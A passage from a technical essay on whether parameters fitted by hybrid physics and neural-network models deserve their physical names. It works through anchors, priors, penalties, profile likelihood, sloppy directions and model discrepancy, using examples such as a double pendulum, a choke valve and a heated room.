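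But the theorem treats all one-to-one relabellings of a latent as the same, so "in some form" includes the negative of the level, or a code that assigns numbers to levels in a jumbled order, as equally natural latents. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee even a tracking claim. If the two cameras share one lamp, the natural latent is the level and brightness together, and the rotated pair from the start of this section is just as natural. Many pairs of observables have no natural latent beyond a trivial one, because an exact one exists only if some quantity can be read from both observables and accounts for their whole connection.

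The theorem also doesn't provide the function that translates Bob's latent into Alice's. To find that function, and to learn which of Bob's numbers corresponds to a half-full tank, someone needs photographs of tanks whose levels they already know.

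## Adding assumptions that make a quantity identifiable

Photographs of tanks with known levels would serve as an anchor. Designers of hybrid models have several other anchors, most of them easier to obtain than a measurement. Any of them can give a quantity a single value, but whether that value is the physical quantity it is named after depends on whether the anchor is correct. Readers therefore need to know which anchor the designer used and where it came from.

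| Anchor | Freedom it removes | What the name then rests on |
|---|---|---|
| A known value, such as a weighed mass | A shared scale, as between mass and stiffness | The source of that value |
| A known functional form | The network's ability to imitate the physical term | The form being right over the whole range of the data |
| A bound | Values outside the bound, but none inside it | Whoever set the bound |
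| A penalty on the network | Ties between equally good fits | The true missing physics being small or simple in the way the penalty measures |
| A prior on the parameter | Ties, by pulling the value towards an expected one | Earlier knowledge, wherever the data leave the value open |
| Another sensor | Rescaling or mixing of hidden quantities | The sensor's calibration |
| A designed input, such as a known push | A scale shared by all the forces and masses | Knowing the input's size in real units |

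### Mass and potential in a double pendulum

Bhardwaj and Bajaj (2026), in *PHAST*, compared several of these anchors. Their program, also called PHAST, describes a mechanical system by three functions of its position q: the potential energy V, the mass M and the damping D. With one coordinate and a constant mass, the equation is

M q'' = −V'(q) − D(q) q'

The designer can supply V and M or have neural networks learn them. The program always learns D, which cannot be negative, so the energy of an undisturbed system never grows in the equation.

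They tested identifiability in a controlled setting with an undamped double pendulum, in which one rod swings from the end of another. Its mass matrix is 2 × 2 and depends on the angle between the rods. They trained the model to make the equation of motion balance, using the angles, velocities and accelerations, and then compared what it learned with the truth. The table gives means of two runs.

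| What the designer supplied | Error in the mass matrix | Error in the slope of the potential |
|---|---|---|
| The exact potential | 0.011 | (supplied) |
| The exact mass matrix | (supplied) | 0.094 |
| Neither | 2.37 | 6.93 |
| The form of the potential, without its two coefficients | 0.035 | 0.082 |

Supplying either function exactly was enough to recover the other. The fourth row is more useful in practice, because engineers often know a formula but not the numbers in it. Here the formula was −g₁ cos θ₁ − g₂ cos θ₂, with g₁ and g₂ left to training. A looser potential, built from a sparse set of candidate terms, did not work: the errors were 1.79 and 12.05. (That run used a different mass network, which had an error of 0.306 with the exact potential and 0.089 with only its form. More knowledge should not give a larger error, so small differences between means of two runs deserve little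 weight.)

The fourth row can't be right as it stands, however. The equation of motion is

M q'' + C q' + ∇V = 0

where C comes from the derivatives of M. Multiplying M and V by the same constant multiplies every term by that constant, and the sum is still zero. In the fourth row, M, g₁ and g₂ can all double without changing the motion. Bhardwaj and Bajaj state this freedom themselves in an appendix, yet they label the case "identifiable". An error of 0.035 also means that the scale was right to within about 1.5 per cent, since the true matrix has a size of about 2.4 on the same measure. The motion cannot have supplied that scale, and the paper does not say what did. Starting g₁ and g₂ at their true values might have been enough, as might fixing one entry of the matrix. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that the form of the potential determines the mass matrix up to one unknown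 factor. Weighing one of the bobs would supply the factor.

The third row's reported score of 2.37 is close to the score of about 2.4 that a matrix of zeros would get. Zero mass with a flat potential satisfies the equation perfectly for any recording, and shrinking M and V together by a factor of ten makes the squared training error a hundred times smaller. The networks may therefore have learned a mass matrix of roughly the right shape at a tiny scale, or the wrong shape. Comparing the matrices after rescaling would have shown which.

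A known torque at one joint would also fix the scale, because doubling M and V would halve the predicted response to that torque. The paper's forecasting tests all use unforced systems, so none of them provides this information.

#### What a supplied constant contributes

PHAST's list of systems includes a "pendulum with unknown mass", for which the designer supplies the potential −g cos θ and the program learns the mass. For a small bob of mass m on a rod of length ℓ, without drag, Newton's law gives

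mℓ² θ'' = −mgℓ sin θ

A pendulum with a bob of mass m on a rod of length ℓ obeys mℓ²θ'' = −mgℓ sin θ, and dividing by mℓ leaves ℓθ'' = −g sin θ. If g is the usual 9.81, the coefficient of θ'' that the program learns is the length of the rod, and a heavier bob would give the same recording. Bhardwaj and Bajaj say that their g absorbs the product mgℓ. In that case the coefficient is the moment of inertia mℓ², but supplying g requires already knowing the mass. Their simulated pendulum has a mass of 1 and a length of 1, so both coefficients equal 1 and the test cannot distinguish them.

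Three bodies attracting one another by gravity are a better example, because physicists have measured the missing constant. Once the designer enters the gravitational constant, the masses follow, as they do for the Sun and its planets. The names then rest on Cavendish's experiment and its successors, which are about as good a basis as such names can have.

Fixing the time step also helps make damping and stiffness identifiable. PHAST can adjust its internal time step during training. If that step were twice as long as the true one, the model would fit the same motion with half the damping and a quarter of the stiffness, relative to the mass. Bhardwaj and Bajaj recommend a fixed step for studies of identifiability, though they let it vary in their main runs.

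You can't tell from a model's forecasts whether any of these assumptions has been built in. For an electrical circuit, where inductance corresponds to mass and resistance to damping, the average next-step error was 2.64 × 10⁻⁵ whether the physics was supplied in full or in part, and 2.63 × 10⁻⁵ when none was supplied.

### A cap on the damping

The "windy" pendulum in the same paper meets more air resistance when it is horizontal. Its damping coefficient is

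D(θ) = 0.3 + 0.5 |sin θ|

and so ranges from 0.3 to 0.8. Bhardwaj and Bajaj gave the program the form of the potential, with a small network to correct it, and the true base damping of 0.3. A network learned the rest of the damping, and they varied the cap on how large that part could be. The table shows averages over three short training runs. An R² of 1 means perfect recovery of the damping, and an R² of 0 is what a model would get by always guessing the average.

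| Cap on the learned part | Forecast error over 100 steps | R² for damping | Average error in damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.162 | −40.9 | 0.90 |
| 1.0 | 0.175 | −1.5 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.465 | 0.084 |
| 0.25 | 0.180 | −0.08 | 0.105 |

The model with the best forecasts had by far the least accurate damping estimates. Longer training, with five runs per setting, widened the gap. Without a cap, the forecast error was 0.059 and the R² for damping was −90, compared with 0.071 and 0.70 with a cap of 0.5. The average damping error without a cap was 1.33, which was larger than the largest true damping value.

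Bhardwaj and Bajaj describe unrestricted damping as an "error sink" that absorbs mistakes in the potential or the mass. In their algorithm, errors in the damping and the velocity can also offset each other, because PHAST receives only positions and a separate network estimates the velocity. Training scores only the predicted next position, and damping enters the formula for that position only as a factor of 1 − 0.025D on the velocity (for a mass of 1 and a time step of 0.05). Raising D from 0.5 to 2 lowers the factor by about 4 per cent, and velocity estimates that are 4 per cent too high cancel the change. Training can avoid this error, since the program recovered the damping with an R² of 0.996 and no cap when it was given the exact potential and mass.

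The successful cap of 0.5 equaled the true amplitude of the damping in the simulator. Together with the true base value of 0.3, it confined the answer to exactly the right range. Bhardwaj and Bajaj call the bound "physics-calibrated", which is fair if an engineer has measured drag on a similar pendulum. Without that measurement, she could not have found the bound. Caps of 0.5 and 1.0 gave the same forecast error, and no cap gave a lower error, so choosing by forecast accuracy would have led her to use no cap, the worst option.

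With a cap of 0.5, the network must have learned from the data some of how damping varies with angle, because no constant guess can have an R² above zero. But most of the estimated damping's size came from the bound. Even with a cap of 0.5, the R² for this pendulum ranged from 0.18 to 0.70 across the paper's position-only experiments, which do not all use the same settings. When networks also replaced the potential and the mass, the R² was −0.23 even with the correct cap.

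### Penalties on the network's output

Unlike a bound, which requires a specific number, a penalty seems to require only the principle that the physical formula should explain as much as it can. The simplest penalty adds the network's average squared output to the training error. APHYNITY, one of the comparison models in the pendulum experiments of the previous section, works this way.

Such a penalty picks out one value, but that value depends on the experiment. Consider again the spring whose true force is 8x + 50x³, with the model y = kx + g(x), where the network g can make any k fit. If the engineer spreads her measurements evenly from 0 to L metres and keeps the network's output as small as possible, k becomes the slope of the best straight line through the data, which is 8 + 30L². For the same spring, she gets k = 9.2 with stretches up to 20 centimetres and k = 12.8 with stretches up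 to 40 centimetres. If she wants the stiffness for small movements, she should instead require g to have zero slope at x = 0, which gives k = 8 in both experiments. This requirement is an anchor of form, and it also makes clear what she means by "stiffness".

Takeishi and Kalousis show how far the choice of penalty can matter. They generated data from sin x + cos x and fitted a "physical" part a sin(x + c) plus a network:

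- *Smallest network output.* The physical part becomes √2 sin(x + π/4), which equals the whole signal, so the network has nothing to do.
- *No correlation between the two parts.* Any pair with a = cos c + sin c qualifies, so a whole curve of answers remains.
- *No correlation and equal size.* Two answers remain: the physical part is sin x and the network supplies cos x, or the other way round.

All three principles sound reasonable and give about equally good predictions, so Takeishi and Kalousis advise against simply minimising a penalty and reporting the result. Their network takes the physical parameters as extra inputs and trains on many random values of them. A single trained network can then fit the data for any parameter value in the range, which lets the analyst plot the penalty against those values. The penalty does select a value if the plot has a sharp minimum, but if the plot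 is flat, the program's answer is close to arbitrary.

They applied it to real counts of algae and the microscopic animals that eat them, using standard predator-prey equations plus a network. The penalty had visible minima for three parameters but was nearly flat for the rate at which the algae grow without predators, and they advise against interpreting that rate. A penalty on size does not prevent the network from imitating simple growth, but requiring its output to be zero whenever either species is absent would, as in the predator-prey model discussed earlier.

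For a simulated chemical reaction, the smallest-output penalty had a clear minimum away from the true values, so a clear minimum does not guarantee that a penalty selects the right ones. The product of that penalty and the correlation penalty had several minima, one of them at the true values. Takeishi and Kalousis decline to call the product better, because an analyst with real data would not know the true values.

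### Training for flat minima

Penalties on a network's output are hard to design when the network does more than add to the formula. Suppose the physical part computes a pendulum's angle and a network turns the angle into a picture. The network's output is the whole picture, so making it small would be pointless. An earlier regulariser by Takeishi and Kalousis (2021) instead penalises the difference between the full model's prediction and that of a reduced version, with the network disabled or replaced by something simple. The designer must choose a reduced version for each new model.

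Takeishi looks for a method that works for any arrangement. The idea is that a wrong physical parameter probably needs a finely tuned network to compensate for it. If so, a small change in the network's weights would spoil the fit, whereas with the right parameter the network has an easier job and the fit survives such changes. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that other researchers had developed to improve prediction, searches for fits that survive. Each training step has three parts:

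1. Find the small change in the network's weights that raises the training error most.
2. At those altered weights, work out which way to move to reduce the error.
3. Go back to the original weights and make that move.

Takeishi alters only the network's weights in the first part and leaves the physical parameters unchanged. If the fit stayed good when the physical parameters changed, the data would hardly constrain them. Leaving them unchanged mattered in two of the six tests. For recordings of a pendulum, altering everything made the parameter error ten times as large.

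The table gives the average error in the physical parameters for four of the tests, using the Fisher SAM variant. "Output penalty" means the squared output where the parts add together, and the 2021 regulariser elsewhere.

| Test | No restraint | Penalty on weights | Output penalty | Sharpness-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum recordings | 0.020 | 0.0026 | 0.0004 | 0.0037 |
| Simulated chemical reaction | 0.00093 | 0.00007 | 0.00013 | 0.00028 |
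| Film of a pendulum | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.050 |
| Real wind tunnel | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.044 | 0.019 |

The sharpness-aware method always did better than no restraint, but simpler penalties beat it in the first two tests, where the network's output is added to the physical terms. It did best in the other two. The results for the film varied a lot from run to run, and the "true" value for the wind tunnel was suggested by the people who built the tunnel. The method also did best in a light tunnel test with nine unknown parameters, where Takeishi scored only the parameters' proportions because the model doesn't determine their overall scale.

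The remaining test was an oscillator with a restoring force αv − βv³, where the physical part of the model contained only the linear term. The estimate of α was off by 0.19 with the output penalty and by 0.013 with the sharpness-aware method. Takeishi calls the result interesting but doesn't explain it. The spring example above suggests that the output penalty does worse because keeping the network's output small sets the estimate to the slope of the best-fitting straight line, and the cubic term makes that slope differ from α.

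Prediction error was again a poor guide to parameter accuracy. For the pendulum recordings, the output penalty gave the best parameter estimate, but its prediction error was about five times that of the other methods.

Giving a parameter estimated this way its physical name assumes that the missing physics is easy for this particular network to represent. For each value of the physical parameter, Takeishi takes the lowest training error that the network can reach and subtracts the logarithm of a volume that measures how many settings of the weights come close to that error. The method can identify the true value if this difference is lowest there. Nobody has shown which systems meet this condition, and Takeishi says that the method may not find the correct value. Flatness is also an unreliable measure, because rescaling the weights can change it without changing the function that the network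 computes.

### Adversarial training

Another way to restrain a network is to limit the information each latent variable may carry. Koune and Cicirello (2025), in *Adversarial disentanglement by backpropagation with physics-informed variational autoencoder*, do this for engineering structures. Their encoder produces three groups of latents, which represent the parameters of a physical model, surrounding conditions such as temperature, and damage. The decoder combines the physical model with networks that use the other two groups. Each group should carry as much information as possible about its own subject and as little as possible about the others.

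In adversarial training, a second network learns to predict a forbidden quantity, such as temperature, from a group of latents, while training adjusts the encoder to make that prediction fail. This method relies partly on extra measurements, since somebody has to record the temperature and assess the damage for the training data, and partly on the assumption that the physical parameters are unrelated to either.

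Koune and Cicirello report that the method separated the known physics from the other influences in simulations of a beam, an oscillator and a population of bridges. The oscillator's spring stiffness depends on temperature. If training removes all information about temperature from the physical latents, the latent called "stiffness" cannot be the stiffness at the time of measurement. At best it is the stiffness at some reference temperature, which an engineer would have to find out before comparing it with a laboratory test.

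### Priors and the choke valve

Engineers usually have some idea of what a parameter's value should be. In *Identifiability and physical interpretability of hybrid, gray-box models*, Hotvedt, Grimstad and Imsland ask whether this prior knowledge is enough to keep a hybrid model physically interpretable when its parameters are not identifiable. They model a choke valve, which controls the flow from an oil well, and predict the flow of oil from pressures, temperatures and the valve's opening. The model's parameters include the densities of oil and water, the molar mass of the gas, and a discharge coefficient that corrects the theoretical flow. In the hybrid version, a neural network that takes the valve's opening as input replaces both the flow area and the discharge coefficient.

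They give each physical parameter a *prior*, a bell curve whose mean and standard deviation express what engineers expect. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty for each parameter's distance from its prior mean, and the penalty is heavier when the prior is narrower. They first tried this on noise-free data from a simulated valve. The table gives the median results for the non-hybrid model, with densities in kilograms per cubic metre.

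| Parameter | True value | Prior | Fitted without prior | Fitted with prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil density | 760 | 800 ± 33 | 979 | 777 |
| Water density | 1010 | 1025 ± 8 | 1302 | 1027 |
| Gas molar mass (kg/mol) | 0.021 | 0.027 ± 0.003 | 0.028 | 0.022 |
| Discharge coefficient | 1.0 | 0.9 ± 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.99 |

The fit without a prior was perfect, but it put the density of water at 1302 kg/m³, and no oil well produces water that dense. The error is possible because multiplying all three fluid densities in the flow equation by a factor s multiplies the predicted flow by √s, and dividing the discharge coefficient by √s cancels this. The fitted oil and water densities are both 29 per cent too high, which a discharge coefficient at 0.88 (1/√1.29) of its true value would offset. Hotvedt and colleagues found by trial that fixing the discharge coefficient at its true value made all the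 other parameters correct, as this argument predicts. But engineers introduced that coefficient to make up for errors in the model, so they can't look up its true value. By the same algebra, fixing the oil or water density at a measured value should work equally well.

With priors, the estimated values were close to the true ones, and the hybrid model did about as well, with 772 for oil and 1025 for water. On data from six real wells in the Edvard Grieg field, the hybrid reduced the median prediction error from 14.0 to 9.1 per cent. Most parameters stayed within feasible limits, but in wells whose records lacked certain valve openings, some of the learned area curves fell to zero when they should have risen with the opening.

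#### Does such a value only report the prior?

When a prior fixes a parameter that the data do not determine, the reported value may only restate the prior. This happened with the water density in the six wells. Its lowest, median and highest values were all 1025, the prior mean, in both the hybrid and the non-hybrid model, so the estimates added no information about the water. More data of the same kind may not help. A prior normally loses influence as data accumulate, but it still determines the estimate along any direction in parameter space that the data leave completely unconstrained, however long the record becomes.

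Hotvedt and colleagues call a model physically interpretable if its behaviour agrees with physical principles and its physical parameters have feasible values. They do not claim to have measured the parameters, and they argue that true identifiability is rarely achievable in a real plant. They think fixing uncertain parameters outright would be worse, because a wrong fixed value biases the others. This is a reasonable defence of using the model for prediction, but a weak defence of the parameters' physical names, since a parameter that never moved from its prior mean would meet their definition.

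In the simulated valve, the prior mean for oil density was 800, but the fit returned 777, closer to the true 760. The data determine the ratio of the two densities very well, leaving only their shared scale to be set by the priors. The prior on water is by far the narrowest in relative terms, so it carries about 96 per cent of the weight. Balancing the priors as the scale varies gives a scale 1.7 per cent too high, and therefore an oil density of 773 and a water density of 1027, almost what the program found. The oil density therefore reflects what engineers believed about water, converted by a ratio that the data supplied. This is real information, and it is as good as the belief about water. If the prior mean for water had been the true 1010, the same calculation would have given 762 for oil.

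In the real wells, some parameters moved far from their priors. One gas molar mass reached 0.045, six standard deviations above its prior mean and heavier than pure propane. The objection fails for that value, but the value may still not measure the gas, because a parameter can also move to compensate for a fault in the equations.

An analyst can find out how much of a value comes from the prior by shifting each prior mean in turn and refitting the model. If shifting the prior mean for water by 1.5 per cent also changes the estimated oil density by 1.5 per cent, then interpreting that estimate as the oil's density depends on the water prior. Removing this dependence requires new information. Hotvedt and colleagues note that designed experiments on a well are often too expensive, because the well has to operate away from its best operating point during them. Measuring the density of one oil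 sample in a laboratory would not interrupt production, and it would fix the scale, which records of flows and pressures cannot do.

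## Finite data and wrong equations

A modeller can report the wrong number even when the equations and the anchors allow only one value for a quantity. Her data may be too few or too noisy to determine the value with useful precision. Or her equations may be false, in which case even unlimited data would give a very precise value that differs from the physical one. She needs to know which problem she has, because more measurements improve precision but also make a wrong model's answer look more trustworthy.

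### Profile likelihood

An engineer wants to know how well a small building holds heat. She turns on a heater of known power P and records x, the number of degrees by which the room is warmer than the air outside. The simplest model is

C x' = P − x/R

where the capacity C is the energy that warms the building by one degree, and the resistance R is the temperature difference that drives one kilowatt out of it. If the room starts at the outdoor temperature, then

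x(t) = PR(1 − e^(−t/RC))

Both R and C are structurally identifiable, because the final temperature gives R and the speed of warming then gives C.

Suppose that P is 2 kW, R is 10 degrees per kilowatt and C is 1 kilowatt-hour per degree. The room would eventually settle at 20 degrees above the outdoor temperature, but the engineer stops after four hours. Her hourly readings are 1.90, 3.63, 5.18 and 6.59 degrees, from a thermometer with a typical error of 0.2. (These are the exact values, to keep the arithmetic simple.) To see how well they determine R, she computes its *profile likelihood*:

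1. Fix R at a trial value.
2. Refit all the other parameters, here only C, to make the misfit as small as possible. The misfit is the sum of ((reading − model)/0.2)² over the readings.
3. Repeat for other values of R and plot the smallest misfit against R.
4. Draw a line 3.84 above the lowest point. The values of R below the line form an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval.

| Trial R | Best C | Rise in misfit |
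|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.82 | 6.4 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 20 | 1.09 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1.16 | 2.9 |
| Infinite | 1.17 | 3.5 |

The interval for R starts at about 5.5 and has no upper limit, because a perfectly insulated building would have warmed up in almost the same way over the first four hours. The capacity is much better determined, between roughly 0.85 and 1.2.

A profile that crosses the line on both sides gives a finite interval. One that crosses on only one side, as here, shows that R is practically non-identifiable. A completely flat profile indicates a structural problem, because the other parameters can exactly cancel any change. The engineer would get a flat profile for R if she did not know the heater's power, because she could double R and halve both P and C without changing the temperature.

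Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021), in *On structural and practical identifiability*, call a model and its data practically identifiable if every confidence interval is finite, even if an interval runs from 1 to 1,000. This criterion still separates the two problems, because enough extra data of the same kind will make a one-sided interval finite, but won't help if the profile is flat. If the engineer repeated her experiment and got the same readings, each rise in the table would double, and perfect insulation would be ruled out at 7.1. A single later reading would help more. After ten hours the real room is 12.6 degrees warmer than outside, while a perfectly insulated room with C = 1.17 would be 17 degrees warmer than outside. Wieland and colleagues recommend choosing new measurements in this way, at the times when the curves along the profile differ most. If she can't take more measurements,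 she can drop heat loss from the model, which removes R and the risk that someone will misread it.

#### The shortcut through the Fisher information matrix

Computing a profile means refitting the model many times, so programs often report intervals from the *Fisher information matrix* instead. The matrix measures how sharply the misfit curves at the best fit, and using it amounts to replacing the profile with a parabola of the same curvature. For the room, this gives an interval for R from 0.9 to 19.1. Both ends are misleading. With a resistance of 0.9, the room could never get more than 1.8 degrees warmer than the air outside, and it was already 6.6 degrees warmer. The upper end suggests that the data limit R to 19.1, but they place no upper limit on it.

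The shortcut's interval also depends on how the modeller writes the parameter. If she fits the logarithm of R instead of R, the same readings give an interval of 4.0 to 24.9, while the profile interval stays the same. The shortcut is accurate for models that are linear in their parameters, but nearly all differential equation models are not, and Wieland and colleagues warn against relying on the shortcut for those models.

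#### Sloppy models

From R = 6 down, the rows of the table predict the same temperature to within 0.3 degrees after two and a half hours, but after a full day their predictions range from 12 to 41 degrees above the outdoor temperature. So a model can give precise predictions while its parameters are poorly constrained, provided that the predictions resemble the data it was fitted to.

Modellers call a model *sloppy* if its fit depends strongly on a few combinations of parameters and hardly at all on others. These combinations are the eigenvectors of the matrix of second derivatives of the misfit. An eigenvector with an eigenvalue near zero is a sloppy direction, along which the parameters can change a lot without making the fit much worse. In the room, raising R by 1 per cent and C by 0.18 per cent is a step in the sloppy direction. An equally large step at right angles to it, which mostly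 changes C, raises the misfit about 360 times as much.

### Checking a hybrid model after training

Profiles take a lot of computation for a hybrid model, because each point on the curve requires retraining the neural network. Giampiccolo, Reali and colleagues (2024) used sloppy directions instead in *Robust parameter estimation and identifiability analysis with hybrid neural ordinary differential equations*. They first searched widely for good starting values of the physical parameters, since training only improves a fit locally, and then trained the parameters and the network together. Afterwards they computed the sloppy directions for all the parameters at once, including the network's weights.

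Sloppy directions usually mix nearly all of a model's parameters, so the program needs a threshold for deciding which parameters are non-identifiable. It projects each physical parameter's direction onto the space spanned by the sloppy directions, and labels the parameter non-identifiable if the projection has more than 5% of the direction's total squared length. For the other parameters, it computes confidence intervals from the Fisher information matrix.

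Giampiccolo and colleagues tested the method on simulated data from three known models, after replacing part of each model with a network. They used both noise-free data and data with noise whose standard deviation was 5 per cent of each variable's range. In the table, the value for noise-free data comes before each slash and the value for noisy data comes after it.

| Model | States measured | Parameters labelled identifiable | Largest error among them |
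|---|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey | 2 of 2 | 0 / 0 of 1 | – |
| Cell death | 8 of 8 | 2 / 2 of 9 | 0.4% / 5% |
| Cell death, two parameters supplied | 8 of 8 | 4 / 4 of 7 | 0.3% / 13% |
| Cell death, two parameters supplied | 2 of 8 | 3 / 3 of 7 | 0.2% / 12% |
| Yeast metabolism | 7 of 7 | 13 / 12 of 13 | 2% / 53% |
| Yeast metabolism | 2 of 7 | 6 / 4 of 13 | 9% / 11% |

Some failures did not come from the network. In the cell death model with all states measured, the estimated rate at which two molecules bind was 29 times too high and the rate at which they separate was 51 times too high, but the sloppy directions for these rates contained no network weights. The bound pair can also react, and the fit recovered that rate. The binding rate divided by the sum of the separation and reaction rates is 0.0149 for the fitted values and 0.0148 for the true ones. The data therefore determined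 this ratio to within half a per cent, and a modeller could safely report it in place of the binding and separation rates.

#### A penalty that did not help

In the Lotka-Volterra predator-prey model, a network supplied the effects of the two species on each other, and the unknown parameter was the prey's birth rate. The true rate was 1.3, but the program estimated it as 0.80 without noise and 0.74 with it, even though both models fitted the data well. Raising the birth rate alone by 10 per cent changed the predicted populations, but they hardly changed when Giampiccolo and colleagues also moved the network's weights along the sloppy direction.

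They then checked whether a penalty on the size of the network's output would restore the right value. They trained the network with the birth rate fixed at each of 50 values between 0.013 and 3, and plotted the penalty. Up to a birth rate of about 2, the quality of the fit did not depend on the rate, so the penalty would have determined the estimate. The penalty was not lowest at 1.3. This is understandable, because the deaths that the network has to represent are not small, and the penalty is smaller at birth rates that leave the network little to represent.

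Even the structural fix described earlier, which makes the network output zero whenever either species is absent, might not be enough when there are only 21 observations and predators were present in all of them.

#### How much the label "identifiable" is worth

With noisy data and only two states measured, the program labelled one rate in the cell death model identifiable and estimated it at 29.5, close to the true 28.8. But the estimate's confidence interval ran from −69 to 128. That range includes negative values, which are impossible for a rate, and is so wide that the estimate was close to the true value by luck. Giampiccolo and colleagues note that their intervals are only lower bounds on the real uncertainty. A user should therefore check the interval before relying on the label.

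The tests were also easier than real problems because the program was given the starting values of all the states, including unmeasured ones, and searched for each parameter in a range centred on its true value on a logarithmic scale. For yeast, some labels depend on the chosen thresholds. A better experiment may help more than a better test, as it did in the epidemic simulations when the measurements covered two outbreaks instead of one.

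### When the equations are wrong

All of these intervals assume that the equations are correct. *Model discrepancy* is the difference between the real process and the model's equations at their best parameter values. For a physical parameter, "best" has to mean the true value, which may not be the value that fits the data best.

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, showed the consequences with a very simple example. A machine turns effort x into work y. In the model y = θx, where θ is the machine's efficiency. The real machine loses some work to friction, and its output is

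y = 0.65x/(1 + x/20)

The true efficiency is 0.65, which is the slope of this curve at zero effort, where friction has no effect.

Least squares gives θ = Σxy/Σx², an average of the ratios y/x in which each reading has the weight x². If the inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 4, the average x with these weights is 3. The ratio at x = 3 is 0.65/1.15 = 0.565, so the estimate settles near 0.57 however many readings there are. O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, gives results for three ranges of effort, with the uncertainty in brackets:

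| Readings | x from 0.1 to 2 | x from 0.1 to 4 | x from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

In the middle column, the truth is three standard deviations from the estimate with 11 readings and more than six with 91. A profile likelihood would not reveal the problem, because for this model it is a perfect parabola that narrows around the wrong value as data accumulate. In *Uncertainty quantification*, Wilkinson calls this value *pseudo-true*, the statisticians' term for the value that brings the wrong model closest to the data.

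But the table does contain a warning, because the estimates from low and high effort, 0.611 and 0.528, differ by far more than their uncertainties can explain. An engineer can notice this by fitting separate parts of her data, without knowing the true efficiency.

O'Hagan's other example is an object that heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. The model for its temperature is θ₁t e^(−θ₂t), but the real cooling is not exponential. With 91 readings from the longest of three time ranges, the cooling parameter θ₂ was estimated at 0.401, close to its true value of 0.413, but the initial heating rate θ₁ was estimated at 12.8 instead of 10. The shortest range gave a much better heating rate, 10.6, but a cooling parameter of only 0.159. An accurate estimate of one parameter is therefore no evidence that the other estimate is accurate.

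The "true" value of θ₂ is also unclear, since the real process has no exponential cooling rate. O'Hagan had to define a true value, using the slope of the logarithm of the real curve at its point of inflection. Someone else could reasonably choose another point and get a different value. When a parameter belongs to a false equation, its name may not refer to anything until someone supplies such a definition.

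The errors can be large even in textbook physics. Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, simulated a ball falling through air with gravity set to 10 metres per second squared. Fitting the formula for a fall without air resistance gave 7.41 instead. They also fitted the model of an undamped spring of known mass to a damped oscillation and got a stiffness of 1.76. They give the true stiffness as 2, but the curve they simulated, e^(−0.5t) cos(√2 t), is the motion of a damped spring of stiffness 2.25, so the error is larger than they report.

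### Adding a flexible correction

The obvious remedy is to add the discrepancy to the model as an unknown function:

y = θx + δ(x) + noise

The standard approach, which Kennedy and O'Hagan introduced in 2001, gives δ a *Gaussian process* prior, a probability distribution over smooth curves, here centred on zero. O'Hagan reports that the interval for θ becomes much wider with this term and no longer shrinks around the wrong value. The interval still misses 0.65.

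As with a neural network added to a formula, any θ at all can fit, because the correction

δ(x) = 0.65x/(1 + x/20) − θx

reproduces the real output exactly. The choice therefore falls to the prior, and this prior prefers small corrections that vary around zero. With θ = 0.565, the correction stays between −0.09 and 0.06. With the true 0.65 it is never positive and reaches −0.43 at x = 4. The prior makes the truth look implausible. Li and Xiong report an average estimate of 0.535 from 31 readings and 0.533 from 61, which is further from the truth than plain least squares.

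O'Hagan finds that predictions within the range of the data become accurate and improve with more readings, but predictions beyond that range eventually fail. This explains a disagreement about priors. *A Framework for the Bayesian Calibration of Complex and Data-Scarce Models* (2026) recommends a "form free" discrepancy, with no advance restrictions on its shape. That is sensible advice for prediction, but poor advice for anyone who wants to interpret θ as the machine's efficiency.

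#### What kind of knowledge helps

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true value only with realistic priors on the discrepancy. In O'Hagan's version, the correction must be zero with zero slope at x = 0, and must be falling at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5. An engineer could justify these conditions by knowing that friction wastes no work at very low effort and wastes more as effort rises. Under these conditions, the average estimates are 0.641 and 0.638. The condition on the slope at zero matters most because it defines "efficiency" as the slope of the real curve where friction vanishes.

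Li and Xiong's method requires less detailed knowledge, and its assumption is easier to state. The modeller specifies the average discrepancy at the true parameter value. The default of zero gives 0.574. Requiring the discrepancy to average zero only for efforts below 1, where friction is small, gives 0.629. Supplying the exact average gives 0.650, but calculating that average requires the true efficiency. The modeller still has to supply some value, because Li and Xiong prove that leaving the average unknown makes the parameter unidentifiable again.

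Ordinary least squares can also give the wrong parameter value when the model's error averages zero. In another of their examples, the real output is 3x + sin(2πx) for x between 0 and 1. The sine averages zero, but it is positive for x below 1/2 and negative above 1/2, so fitting θx gives θ = 2.52 instead of 3.

*Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding a discrepancy term when the errors left after fitting show a smooth pattern. The errors in the machine example show such a pattern, since the fitted line is too low for efforts below 3 and too high above 3. O'Hagan notes that it takes a lot of data to see this curvature. The review credits the term with preventing biased parameter estimates. The machine example shows that the term does not always do so, though the review also calls for careful priors.

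The discrepancy term sometimes works well. *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) describes a blood-flow model with one component missing. Without a discrepancy term, the estimated resistance of the blood vessels became more biased as the missing component grew. With the term and priors derived from the physics, the intervals covered the true values. But an interval that covers the true value may still be wide, and nobody could check the coverage in a real patient from pressure and flow alone. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) takes the more cautious view that users of the standard approach should not expect calibrated parameters to have physical meanings when there is discrepancy.

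### Fitted buildings and real walls

Both faults occur in the thermal models that engineers fit to real buildings. These models are usually networks of a few resistances and capacities, connected like parts of an electrical circuit, and the heated room is the smallest example. Engineers first want them for controlling the heating, which requires only good predictions. *Analysing uncertainty in parameter estimation and prediction for grey-box building thermal behaviour* (Brastein, Ghaderi and colleagues, 2020) treats it as an assumption that the fitted numbers are also properties of the building, and this assumption fails if the parameters are not identifiable.

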